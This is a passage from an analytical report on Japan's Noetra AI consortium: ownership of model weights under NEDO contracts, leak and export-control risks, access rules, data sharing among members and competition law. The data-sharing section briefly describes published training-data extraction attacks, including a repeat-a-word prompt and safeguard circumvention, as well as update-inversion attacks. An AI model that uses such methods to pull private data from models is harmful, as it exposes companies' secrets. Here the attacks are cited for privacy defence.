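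AIST's half keeps the usual rule, under separate terms from NEDO, so the owner of an invention depends on which half of the project produced it. That may be hard to tell, because some people, such as Daisuke Okanohara, have a leading role in both halves. If his team develops a new training method, AIST normally keeps it if the team records it as AIST's work, but it goes to NEDO if the team records it as Noetra's.

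### What NEDO takes and what it licenses back

Article 4 of NEDO's special terms gives NEDO the project's patents, designs and designated know-how, free of charge. It also transfers the copyright in software, databases and manuals, and in any other work that Noetra plans to license to others. Noetra applies for patents in its own name and hands them over after registration, unless NEDO wants them sooner. Copyright passes when NEDO receives a notice describing the work. NEDO keeps all these rights even if the project ends at a stage gate.

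The article covers only what Noetra creates for the project, so Preferred Networks keeps its existing PLaMo model. The standard contract lets Noetra record important technical information it already owns and seal the document in NEDO's presence. If the two later disagree about who owns some know-how, they can open the document. Noetra has to apply within two months of signing, and NEDO planned to sign in late August, so the deadline has probably passed. The procedure covers only Noetra's own information, so a shareholder that lends its methods to Noetra needs separate proof of what it brought.

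Under article 9, Noetra must apply to NEDO for a licence to use what it has built. NEDO must grant the licence if the plan would help the national economy and people's daily lives, and if Noetra has the skills and money to carry it out. A licensee of know-how must also keep it secret. Noetra can ask for a lower royalty, so NEDO presumably intends to charge one. The article has no safety test, though NEDO could perhaps refuse a dangerous use because it would not help people's lives.

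Only the contractor can apply under Article 9. A robot maker outside the project can ask NEDO for a licence, but these terms do not entitle it to one even if it meets both tests.

Article 10 creates the priority exploitation right, a time-limited exclusive licence to intellectual property that NEDO owns. An inventor, the company the inventor belongs to, or somebody they nominate can apply for it. NEDO applies the tests in article 9. It must give reasons if it refuses, and must revoke the right if the holder stops meeting the tests. The article refers to "the next article" for a definition of the exclusive licence, but article 11 deals only with costs, so the reference is probably a drafting mistake.

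The right normally lasts up to five years from the day the holder signs a licence with NEDO. NEDO can extend this period if the holder needs more time to recover its investment, or shorten it if NEDO explains why. In return, the holder pays to maintain the patents, deals with infringers and must try to put the invention to use quickly.

### Exclusive rights in a project meant to prevent monopoly

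If a contractor company and its members have agreed on who may claim these exclusive rights, NEDO follows their agreement. Noetra's shareholders probably count as members, although NEDO may have meant the rule for research associations. The four core members could therefore have reserved the rights for themselves in a shareholders' agreement that nobody outside Noetra has seen.

Without such an agreement, the inventor's company can claim the right, but the terms don't specify which company a seconded engineer belongs to. If it is the home employer, companies could obtain exclusive licences by lending engineers to Noetra. If a Sony engineer and a Honda engineer invented something together, either company could apply for the right without the other's consent, but it would need that consent to nominate an outsider.

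Such exclusive rights are in tension with NEDO's aim of preventing a monopoly. There are some safeguards: NEDO can refuse an application, companies that already have a licence keep it, and each right covers a particular patent, piece of software or item of know-how, not the whole model. But one patent may be enough to keep competitors out if the model can't run without it. Noetra plans to supply a model every year, so after five years of exclusive use a model may have little commercial value for anyone else.

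The inventors and their companies can claim exclusive use of copyright or know-how until Noetra submits its final report, and NEDO may not give new licences to anyone else before then. Yet NEDO also wants Japanese companies to receive model weights every year. It could meet both conditions by letting Noetra sublicense the model, but the terms do not mention sublicensing. The restriction also might not apply to the weights, if they are not intellectual property.

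### Whether the contract covers the weights

NEDO's call for proposals and basic plan both promise trained weights to Japanese companies, but the special terms never mention weights. NEDO almost certainly meant to own them. Whether it does depends on the categories in its contracts:

| Category | Do the weights fit? | What follows if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Software copyright | Doubtful, because a training run calculates the numbers and nobody writes them | NEDO owns them once it receives a notice |
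| Database copyright | Doubtful, because users cannot look up separate entries in them | Same as for software |
| Patent | Not the numbers themselves, but perhaps a training method or a program that uses them | NEDO owns the patent after registration |
| Know-how | Yes, while they are secret and if NEDO designates them | NEDO owns them, and both sides keep them secret |

Article 4 also covers the copyright in works that Noetra plans to license to others. This seems to describe the weights, but the provision applies to them only if they are a work protected by copyright.

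The weights fit best under know-how, which the March 2025 version of NEDO's standard contract defines as valuable technical information that other intellectual property rights don't cover and that its holders can keep secret. NEDO has to designate the information after consulting Noetra, and both must normally keep it secret for five years. This classification would work if a few dozen companies received the weights under confidentiality agreements, but a public download would end the secrecy it requires.

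An exclusive right to know-how normally ends five years after NEDO designates the know-how, even if the holder signed its licence later. If NEDO designated the weights in March 2027 and licensed them exclusively in March 2029, the exclusive right would last only three years.

If NEDO designates nothing and a court finds no copyright in the weights, control would depend mainly on who has the files and what they have promised in contracts. NEDO may own the servers, but that would not give it exclusive rights to the weights stored on them.

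Companies can avoid this uncertainty by covering the model explicitly in their contract. The Japan Patent Office offers a template licence based on a fictional case, in which a startup and a maker of rehabilitation equipment develop an AI model that detects falls in care homes. The two companies list the customised model among the results of their work and allocate the copyright by contract. They negotiate use of the model separately, and the equipment maker asks to be the only user because it supplied data and expertise. NEDO could similarly add a clause to Noetra's contract stating who controls the weights and who may copy them.

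### A release limited to Japan

Noetra is to start releasing trained weights within Japan during the project and continue after it ends, according to NEDO's summary of the winning proposal. The summary describes a managed release that is meant to be transparent, serve the public interest and make Japanese industry more competitive. The early start is meant to let companies build on the version due by March 2029 while Noetra works on the final one, according to NEDO's basic plan.

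The launch announcement, which NEC issued through a newswire, is less specific. It promises to make the models available externally in stages, without limiting them to Japan. NEDO's stated plan is a national limit, but Noetra may not have settled the details.

NEDO's documents do not define "Japanese user". Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and Honda's factories in the United States might both qualify. NEDO also wants companies to use the model to expand overseas. Exporting a robot that runs the model on its own computer also exports the weights, so strictly limiting the model to Japanese users would keep Japanese manufacturers from selling some of their best machines abroad.

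The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, and either version fits on a portable drive. Suppose each company with a copy has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, and leaks are independent. If only Noetra's 44 shareholders have copies, the chance of at least one leak is 36 percent in the first year and 89 percent over five years. With 200 companies, it is 87 percent in the first year.

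Noetra could give each company a slightly different version of the weights to trace leaks, though a skilled user might remove the identifying differences. It could also encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved machines. This would make copying harder, but many factory robots may not have suitable chips. The safest method is to keep the weights on Noetra's servers and offer an API. But a robot that has to react within milliseconds can't wait for a distant server, and NEDO has promised companies the weights themselves.

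After a leak, Noetra can sue a company that breaks its licence, and Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act can protect data that a business supplies only to selected users. Neither remedy is much use against a foreign developer that downloaded the file from an anonymous website.

NEDO's standard contract requires Noetra to try to prevent leaks, report any that occur and take legal action against those responsible. If Noetra breaches the contract, NEDO can cancel it and charge a penalty of 10 percent of the value of the cancelled work, not counting later fiscal years. If NEDO cancelled a full year's work worth 383.4 billion yen, the penalty would be about 38 billion yen. But Noetra only has to try to prevent leaks, so a leak does not prove that it broke the contract.

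### What export control adds

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act can block some transfers that a model's licence would allow. Article 25, which the Japan Ministry of Defense reproduces in an extract, requires METI's permission to supply certain technology abroad or to non-residents. It covers technology for designing, making or using listed goods. A model that only answers questions in Japanese would probably need no permit. A later version could need one if it learned to operate advanced machine tools, some of which are on the list.

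According to NEDO's summary of the rules for applicants, METI can extend the permit requirement to unlisted technology with a possible military use by notifying the exporter. The controls also cover technical training and seminars. They depend mainly on where a person lives, not on nationality, though they also apply to some residents of Japan who are under strong foreign influence. If Noetra wanted to limit its model to Japanese nationals, it would have to write that rule itself.

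Noetra will work with 13 research institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). According to the same report, Noetra promised to open its models widely to Japanese companies while complying with the revised trade law. Noetra may need METI's permission to send the weights of a later model to researchers in Britain.

Noetra might need a permit to send its weights to three foreign partners, but not to put them online for everybody. Companies do not need a permit to make technology public if anyone can obtain it. Nagoya University's *公知の技術等とは* (2022), which gives guidance to researchers, explains that this exemption does not apply when a company publishes something in order to supply particular recipients. The university advises getting a permit first if a confidentiality agreement or a change of plan might restrict who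 can see the material.

A release limited to Japan does not count as public, so export controls still apply to any listed technology in it. These controls strengthen the national limit as long as the files stay within the approved group. Once leaked weights are freely available online, they may count as public, and the controls would then have little effect.

### Five access rules

Noetra's investors and NEDO could choose among several rules, and consortia elsewhere face much the same choice. The table assumes that a jointly owned company decides who gets the model.

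| Access rule | Who can refuse a user | Who can cut off a user after misuse | What early access is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core members first | The board, which the core members usually control | The board, if the model runs on the company's servers | A lead over minority members and outsiders |
| Members only | The board, within the limits of the members' agreement | The board, but a member with a copy can keep running it | A lead over outsiders, but not over other members |
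| Any firm on fair terms | The company, on published grounds | The company, on published grounds | Little, if everyone gets access on the same day |
| Nationals only | Whoever checks eligibility, such as the company or a state agency | The same body, if it controls the servers | A lead over foreign rivals until the weights leak |
| Open weights | Nobody | Nobody | Only the time members had before publication |

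Misuse is hardest to act against when core members get the model first. Suppose a core member removes a safety limit and its robots injure people as a result. Its director might have to abstain from the vote to cut off its access, but the other three core members would know that they could be cut off in the same way. An outside safety officer with authority to suspend any user would solve part of this problem.

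If only members may use the model, every user has signed an agreement and owns shares, so the company could fine a member or make it sell its stake. But an outsider can then get access only by buying shares, which existing members can refuse to sell to a competitor.

Fair terms need to specify how fees are set and who hears appeals. A carmaker would hardly notice a flat licence fee of 500 million yen a year, but a workshop with sales of 300 million yen could not pay it. A fee based on sales would be fairer. The company also needs somebody independent to hear appeals, because its owners may compete with the firms it turns away. Courts can sometimes order companies to share a facility, but a small firm may not survive long enough to win such a case.

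With open weights, a small firm can use the model without asking anyone for permission. But if a user turns the model into a weapon, the consortium can do little more than refuse that user technical support and later versions.

Some projects combine these rules. The AI Robot Association, a Japanese non-profit, plans to collect more than 100,000 hours of robot movement data and train a model on it. It will offer basic versions of both for free, charge for more, and grant usage rights to encourage others to add data. The association wants feedback on its model from around the world, whereas NEDO wants Noetra's weights to stay in Japan.

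The value of early access depends on what customers do before competitors get the model. Suppose core members receive a robot model six months before everybody else. Each month during that period, ten factories sign five-year contracts with robot suppliers, and each contract brings the supplier 50 million yen in profit. The core members win all 60 contracts, worth 3 billion yen. With equal access they would have won half, so the head start is worth 1.5 billion yen. Those factories can't switch to a competitor until four and a half to five years after general release.

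The same head start is worth almost nothing if factories can use an equally good open model. Noetra's first model is only meant to match such models, but METI wants later ones to handle more kinds of data and reason more deeply, according to NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026), a briefing on the related robot programme. The shareholders could therefore agree on equal access now without giving up much. This will be harder once Noetra has a model that no competitor can get elsewhere.

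### When one developer chooses, and when a government overrules it

Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview when it restricted access in April 2026. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better at finding them.

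Early access gave those organisations time to repair their systems before attackers could use similar tools. Their lead over the general public was short, because on 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic thus replaced a limit on who could use a model with a limit on what users could do with it.

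A consortium could copy this method, but its members would have to agree on who gets early access. In a group like Noetra, a bank and an insurer might want it to protect their systems, and so might a security company that could sell what it learned. Anthropic did not have to choose among 44 owners. A consortium could avoid some disputes by having someone without shares rank applicants by how many people would suffer if their systems failed.

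On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic still owned the models but could not offer them to customers until it restored access on 1 July.

The order could take effect because Anthropic keeps its weights private and can switch off access. If Nvidia publishes the weights of Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027 as planned, a similar order could stop further official downloads but would not affect existing copies, so a government that wants a say over open weights has to act before they are published.

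In Japan, METI could require a permit to transfer Noetra's model abroad, even if the board and NEDO had both approved the transfer. It would need such an order less than the American government did, because it oversees NEDO, which pays for the model and expects to own it. A shareholder that builds products on the model therefore needs a plan for losing access, even if it trusts every other shareholder.

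## What data members share and what they hold back

Companies that argue over access to a finished model may be just as reluctant to part with the records needed to train it.

### Why the most useful data is often the most secret

The web does not have enough records of movement, heat and wear to train robots, according to METI's *産業データ・AI政策について* (2026). METI therefore wants to use the data inside companies, which it puts at about 60 percent of the world's data. Manufacturers hold more than a fifth of that company data. These figures come from an old industry forecast, so they are rough.

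Production data can reveal a product's specifications, the settings used to make it and its usual defects, as Tsunato Nakai of Mitsubishi Electric, which has invested in Noetra, explains in *AIサービスの顧客共創を支える安全なデータ利活用基盤* (2026). A toolmaker that saw a rival's logs might learn how fast the rival cuts a difficult alloy and how many parts it scraps.

Vehicle data poses the same problem. Self-driving systems need examples of rare situations, as Telematics Wire notes in its coverage of a data project by the Japanese company Tier IV. A carmaker's recordings of near-collisions contain such examples but also show where its software fails.

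### The incentive to contribute little and use much

Suppose each of a consortium's 44 members can supply one batch of records. Supplying a batch costs its owner 100 million yen, including the value of any secrets the batch reveals. Each batch improves the model enough to earn every member 10 million yen.

If all 44 members contribute their batches, each earns 440 million, or 340 million after costs. A member that withholds its batch while the others contribute earns 430 million and pays nothing, so it is 90 million better off. Every member faces the same choice, and if all of them withhold, nobody earns anything.

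A core member with many products might earn 120 million from its own batch and contribute whatever the others do. The model would then learn mostly from core members' factories and probably work best there.

Subsidies reduce the problem but may not solve it. GENIAC, the government's AI support programme, pays half of a large company's costs in its data projects and two-thirds for smaller firms and startups, according to METI's reference slides of March 2026. In the example, a batch would still cost a large company 50 million yen and a smaller firm or startup about 33 million, well above the 10 million its owner gains from it. The state would also have to require companies to share the data it subsidised.

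A consortium could instead deny the model to members that supply no data. Each member would then contribute, but perhaps only a thousand hours of a machine running normally. To reward useful data, the consortium could train a small model with and without each batch and compare the results. This test fails when three toolmakers supply similar records, because removing any one toolmaker's batch changes nothing, so all three batches appear worthless. The consortium could share the credit among them by adding the batches in many different orders and averaging each batch's effect, as the Shapley–Shubik index does with votes, but this requires many more training runs.

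### A central pool

In the simplest arrangement, members copy their records to the consortium's servers. Engineers there remove names, convert the files to a common format, label them and train the model on the combined data. This usually gives the developers the most freedom, because they can inspect the data and correct mistakes.

Pooling members' records on shared servers exposes the most information, because anyone with access to the servers can read them. In a company like Noetra, some of those people are on loan from competitors. Removing a factory's name may not hide its identity if, for example, only one plant in Japan runs 80 machines of a certain type.

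Members can limit this risk by keeping the records encrypted except inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the server's operator should not be able to read. But even if this protects the records during training, the finished model could still reproduce what it learned from them.

### What researchers have recovered from trained models

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. One method was to ask it to repeat a single word forever, which eventually made it output memorised text.

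Newer models have leaked much longer texts. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recovered about 96 percent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, but only 4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so a famous novel, which is copied and quoted all over the web, is an extreme case. A single day's log from one milling machine is much less likely to be memorised. But a machining program that a company runs on 200 machines might appear in the pool 200 times, so the consortium should remove duplicates before training.

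A model's size also limits how much it can memorise. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model could hold 450 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a 100-terabyte pool but still more than enough for a company's most valuable settings. These studies all used text, and there is much less evidence on sensor records.

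Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. Developers limit how much any one example can change the model and add random noise during training. Google trained a small language model, VaultGemma, this way in 2025 and detected no memorised text, but the model performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. A consortium already behind the frontier would find that loss of performance hard to accept.

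### Training inside each member's site

In federated learning, the records stay where they are and the model travels:

1. The consortium sends each member a copy of the current model.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own records.
3. It sends back only the changes to the weights, called an update.
4. A central server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.
5. The consortium sends out the new version, and the cycle starts again.

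When the server combines members' updates, it usually counts those from members with more records more heavily. Suppose one member has 9,000 records and the other has 1,000. The first member's training raises one of the model's weights by 0.10, and the second's lowers it by 0.20. In the shared model, that weight rises by 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.07, which is close to the larger member's result. A company with many factories can therefore have more influence over the model without having more votes.

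The model updates that members share can reveal the records used to produce them. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and text from updates alone, by searching for inputs that would have produced the same updates. In 2024 Ivo Petrov and colleagues recovered whole batches of up to 128 text sequences almost perfectly. Such attacks get harder when a member trains for many steps before sending an update.

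Members can mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out when the server sums the updates, revealing only the total. But this also hides sabotage, because the server's operator can no longer trace a harmful update to the member that sent it. Nakai proposes running both the local training and the averaging inside trusted execution environments. Mitsubishi Electric is building a prototype with one server and three small devices, a far smaller system than 44 companies would need to train a trillion-parameter model.

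Model size is a serious obstacle to federated learning. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so each member would need at least 56 GPUs just to hold the model during training. Federated learning is more practical for a smaller model, or for a small set of extra weights that members train while keeping the rest fixed.

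### A private copy of a common base

Members can also train a common base model on public and low-risk data. Each member then fine-tunes a copy on its own machines and keeps the result. METI plans a similar structure, with a shared model at the bottom, industry-specific models above it and company-specific models at the top.

A member protects its secret data best by fine-tuning the model on its own site, because the data does not have to leave. The records can still leak if the member instead fine-tunes through an API on the consortium's servers, or if it sells robots that contain the tuned model. The model is also more likely to memorise records when it is trained many times on a small set.

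The drawback is that the base model learns nothing from the private records. If all members save their best data for their own copies, the consortium has built little more than a general model it could have downloaded from someone else.

Fujitsu (2025), another Noetra investor, describes a further option in which companies keep their trained models separate but let them work together. A carmaker's model could query a steelmaker's model about whether a part is likely to crack. Each company could refuse or limit queries, though a rival might still work out the steelmaker's methods from enough answers.

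### Where Noetra's data may come from

Noetra has not announced which of these arrangements it will use. In its project summary, NEDO promises a model that industry can use while protecting its on-site data, but does not explain how.

The GENIAC data projects provide more detail. NEDO's summaries of those projects show that companies plan to process their records before sharing them, and that several of the resulting data sets must go to the project Noetra shares with AIST, the state research institute:

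| Lead organisations | Planned data set | Terms for other users |
|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and Fanuc | About 5,000 hours of robots handling objects, including touch | Paid, with access depending on user and purpose |
| DMG Mori and AIST | At least 100 terabytes from about 1,000 machines at 100 companies | One open part and one restricted part |
| Komatsu and AIST | About 300 gigabytes from at least 600 machines in ten or more factories | Anonymised part only |
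| STATION Ai, a startup centre | About 10,000 hours of factory workers and robots | Set with the factory's owner for data from real sites |
| ELEMENTS | 12,000 items without confidential content, tripled with synthetic data | Open to Japanese businesses that meet its conditions |
| AI Robot Association | About 13,000 hours of household robots | Public |

The first project is the best evidence that competitors will share data at all. Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc are all Noetra investors and together sell about 70 percent of the industrial robots bought in Japan. They plan to agree on a common format and collect new recordings of delicate work, such as plugging in connectors. Recordings made for sharing probably reveal less than years of old production logs would.

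Much of the raw material never reaches the shared set. ELEMENTS expects to start with 50,000 company documents and keep 10,000 after screening them and removing secrets. The robot makers expect to keep less than a third of their 18,000 hours, but mainly because touch data is hard to record well.

DMG Mori argues in its project summary that the market will never bring competitors' data together, so the state must pay for a neutral body to do it. DMG Mori was applying for state money, but the example of the 44 members supports its argument. AIST will host the data and screen applicants for the restricted part. It is neutral among toolmakers because it sells no machine tools, but it is less neutral towards Noetra's competitors because it is Noetra's research partner.

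STATION Ai's project divides rights more clearly than most. A factory keeps the raw recordings made on its site and helps set the terms for the processed version, but it cannot exclude Noetra's project. STATION Ai also plans to work with the American data company Scale AI, even though one reason for building a Japanese model is to keep factory data out of foreign hands.

Companies developing robot models with GENIAC money must also share the data they collect with the AI Robot Association, according to slides on the agriculture ministry's website. Most of these data sets will take one or two years to build, so they are more likely to help Noetra's later models than the one due by March 2027.

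### Who sets the conditions in Catena-X

Catena-X, a data network for the car industry, leaves more of these decisions to the company that owns the data. BMW, SAP, Siemens and others launched it in Germany in 2021, drawing on ideas from Gaia-X, a wider European data project. An association writes the technical standards and common rules, but the network has no central pool of data.

A parts maker keeps its records on its own computers and lists the data it is willing to share. It sets one rule on who may see the offer and another on what a recipient may do with the data, such as tracing a faulty batch. The recipient's software must accept these terms before the transfer starts. The association provides standard wording so that thousands of companies do not have to negotiate every exchange from scratch.

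The software can block a data transfer, but it cannot control what the recipient does with a readable copy. If the recipient secretly trains a model on the records, the parts maker has to discover this and rely on its contract. A large carmaker can also make data sharing a condition of its orders, which leaves a small supplier with no practical way to refuse.

Japan has a similar network for cars and batteries, and some of its uses require companies to reveal little. In METI's example, companies report carbon dioxide totals without having to explain how they make anything. The first reports 3 kilograms for a part, the next adds its own 5 and passes on a total of 8, and the last adds 10 and reports 18.

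Training a robot requires far more detail than that, but Noetra's members could still attach a permitted purpose to each data set, as Catena-X does. A toolmaker might allow training on its data for fault detection but not for designing new tools. The consortium would then have to train separate models, because a single model could be used for both purposes.

### Warnings, incidents and near misses

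Safety information includes test results and reports of accidents and near misses, such as a robot arm that stops a few centimetres from a worker's head. It usually reveals less than production data about how a company makes its products, but it can embarrass the company or be used against it by a competitor's sales staff.

Sharing matters because one company may see too few events to recognise a pattern. Suppose a fault in the shared model causes a near miss once every 10,000 hours of operation, and each of 44 members runs its robots for 1,000 hours a month. A given member has about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing two or more near misses in a month. If all the members pool their reports, the chance rises to about 93 percent.

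The leading American developers have a scheme for sharing some safety information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
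- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or repairing weaknesses. The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow, arguing that this gets useful information to the teams that need it. Competition law also gives rivals a reason to keep such exchanges narrow.

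Members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that this made members' models safer, but it gives no figures and does not identify any release that members delayed because of a warning. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone enforces it.

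The agreement would do little for a robot consortium. A model that misjudges the distance to a worker's hand might count as flawed, but the Forum's examples are all deliberate attacks, and the Forum focuses on large-scale harm. So far the Forum has piloted the sharing among its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and it hopes to include other frontier developers. Neither Noetra nor Nvidia is a member.

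The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reports to a regulator, because companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty. That is plausible, but a regulator might then hear of a series of near misses only after somebody is hurt. American aviation has a compromise in which pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons, while a different agency enforces the rules.

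The AI Robot Association plans something similar on a small scale. It will publish safety guidance based on incidents with its household robots, so that companies entering the market later can learn from them. Noetra has not announced any such scheme for its models.

### Would minority members see the warning?

Under Japan's default company rules, shareholders probably would not be told if a director discovered something likely to cause the company serious harm. The director must report it to the company's statutory auditors, or to the shareholders if the company has no such auditors. Most companies with a board have them.

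A shareholder can ask a court for permission to read the board's minutes, but the court must refuse if reading them would seriously harm the company. Shareholders with 3 percent can inspect the accounting records, which are unlikely to contain safety tests. A shareholder also has to suspect a problem before it uses either right.

Core members are likely to learn of test results much sooner, because they can nominate directors and lend engineers who see the tests. Those directors and engineers may owe Noetra confidentiality, but a core member could still quietly delay its own products. Preferred Networks would probably learn of the results early too, because its chief executive leads model development.

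Sending every test result to all 44 members would create a different danger, because readers could use a description of how to defeat a safeguard to defeat it themselves. The members could instead agree to send all members an alert within 24 hours that identifies the affected version and what to stop doing with it. Only the engineers repairing the fault and an independent safety officer would receive the technical details.

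The duty to warn would have to apply to members as well as the consortium's company, because a fault in the base model may first appear in one member's private fine-tuned copy, where nobody else can see it.

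## What competition law lets members agree

Competitors that warn each other about a dangerous fault rarely break competition law. They take a much bigger legal risk if they also agree not to sell a repaired version before June, because customers then have to wait even if one company could have finished the repair in March.

In most countries, competitors may generally do research together, especially when none could do it as well alone, but they may not use the project to fix the prices of their own products, divide customers or shut out rivals. American courts treat price fixing and market division as illegal whatever the justification, but judge most joint research by the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits.

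A jointly owned company can run its own business, but its owners can't use it to coordinate their separate businesses. In 2006 the US Supreme Court let a joint venture of Texaco and Shell charge one price for the petrol it sold under both brands. In 2010 the court held that American football teams were still separate competitors when they licensed their logos through a company they all owned. By that reasoning, Noetra can set a fee for its model, but Fanuc and Yaskawa can't use a Noetra shareholders' meeting to agree on robot prices.

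### Joint research in the United States, Europe and Japan

Japanese law matters most to Noetra, but American or European law can also apply if an agreement affects customers there.

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to a genuine research venture. It also limits damages if the venture notifies the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing its agreement. Victims of an antitrust violation can then recover only their loss, plus interest and legal costs, rather than the usual three times their loss.

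If an unlawful agreement cost customers $100 million, that notice would cut the damages from $300 million to about $100 million. This is especially valuable to minority members, because a company that has to pay the full amount has no right under federal antitrust law to recover a share from the others. A toolmaker that owns 1 percent of a consortium might be liable if it helped make the unlawful agreement, but not merely because it owns a stake.

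The Act does not protect members that exchange prices or sales figures the research doesn't need, or that restrict each other's unrelated research. For commercial production, it limits damages only if the main facilities are in the United States. Noetra's computing centre will be in Japan, so Noetra could probably rely on that limit for research but not for producing models to sell.

American companies have less official guidance than they used to. Under guidelines from 2000, the antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration with up to a fifth of the market, or joint research if at least three other groups could do comparable work. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines at the end of its term. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on possible new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).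 The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, proposed in its comments presuming that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they stay reasonably limited to work such as research and testing.

The European Union's regulation on research agreements, renewed in 2023, still automatically exempts competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The exemption lasts for the research project and, if the members exploit the results together, for seven years after the first sale. Above 25 percent, the members have to show that the benefits of their agreement outweigh its harm and that customers get a fair share of those benefits.

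The EU exemption also protects minority members. Every member must have full access to the final results, and the others can't charge so much for access that they effectively shut a member out. Members may still divide up the uses, with a carmaker taking vehicles and a toolmaker taking machine tools, for example. They lose the exemption if they fix prices for outside customers (with narrow exceptions for joint sales) or ban each other from independent research once the project ends.

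The Japan Fair Trade Commission's 1993 guidelines on joint research use a lower figure of 20 percent. Joint research by competitors with a combined market share at or below that level usually raises no competition concerns. Above it, the commission considers how close the research is to a finished product, whether the companies could do it alone, and how long and how broadly they will cooperate. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki are far above 20 percent in Japan's market for industrial robots. Their project to record touch data could still be lawful, because such data is expensive to collect and each company remains free to design and price its own robots.

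The Japanese guidelines are more lenient towards research on safety or pollution, which a single company often can't afford. They are stricter when companies with a large combined share develop a technology that others in the industry will need. Refusing to let a competitor join can then be illegal if it would drive that competitor out of the market, but members can avoid this by licensing the results to it on reasonable terms. NEDO's ownership of Noetra's results would help only if NEDO granted such licences.

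### When owners must let competitors in

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A company owned by 14 railways controlled the bridges and the main ferry that trains used to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. Other railways could hardly pass through the city without them, and a newcomer could become an owner only if every existing owner agreed. The Court told the owners to admit any railway on fair and equal terms or face a break-up. They also had to let railways that did not want to buy shares use the facilities for a reasonable charge.

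The Associated Press, a news cooperative with more than 1,200 member newspapers, made it harder for its members' competitors to join. Its board could admit a newspaper without charge if it competed with no member. If a member objected to a local competitor, that newspaper needed a majority vote of the members and had to make a payment, which could exceed $1 million in New York. The Supreme Court struck down these rules in 1945, even though other news agencies existed. The Associated Press could still choose its members, but it could no longer count competition with an existing member against an applicant.

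A consortium that controlled an important model would face similar limits. It could refuse access to a robot startup that could not keep the weights secure, but it would have a weak legal defense if it refused because a core member made similar robots.

Later judgments narrowed the duty to share, mainly for companies acting alone. In *Trinko* (2004), a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon had given AT&T poor access to its local telephone network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage companies from building networks, that judges are poorly suited to setting the terms, and that regulators were already enforcing access. But it treated the railway and news cases differently, because those owners had acted together and a court could simply order them to admit outsiders on equal terms.

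Under American law, a single developer therefore has more freedom to turn away a competitor than 44 owners acting together do. A consortium that one member controls might claim the same freedom, because courts treat a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one business, though they are less consistent about subsidiaries with other shareholders.

Even a group has some freedom to exclude other companies. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a stationery retailer was not automatically illegal. The retailer had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A company refused access to Noetra's first model would probably lose such a case, because it could use an open model instead. Its case would be stronger if a later model were trained on factory data that outsiders could not get.

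European law may require more of a dominant company. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let a car-charging app onto Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that such a refusal could be illegal even if the app could survive without the system, because Google had not built the system only for its own use. Noetra also plans to supply outsiders, but this rule would apply to it only if it dominated a market in Europe, and it is far from dominating one.

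### Safety rules that shut out a competitor

Members can also exclude a company by calling its product unsafe. In the United States, McDonnell & Miller sold most of the devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, started selling a version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler safety code.

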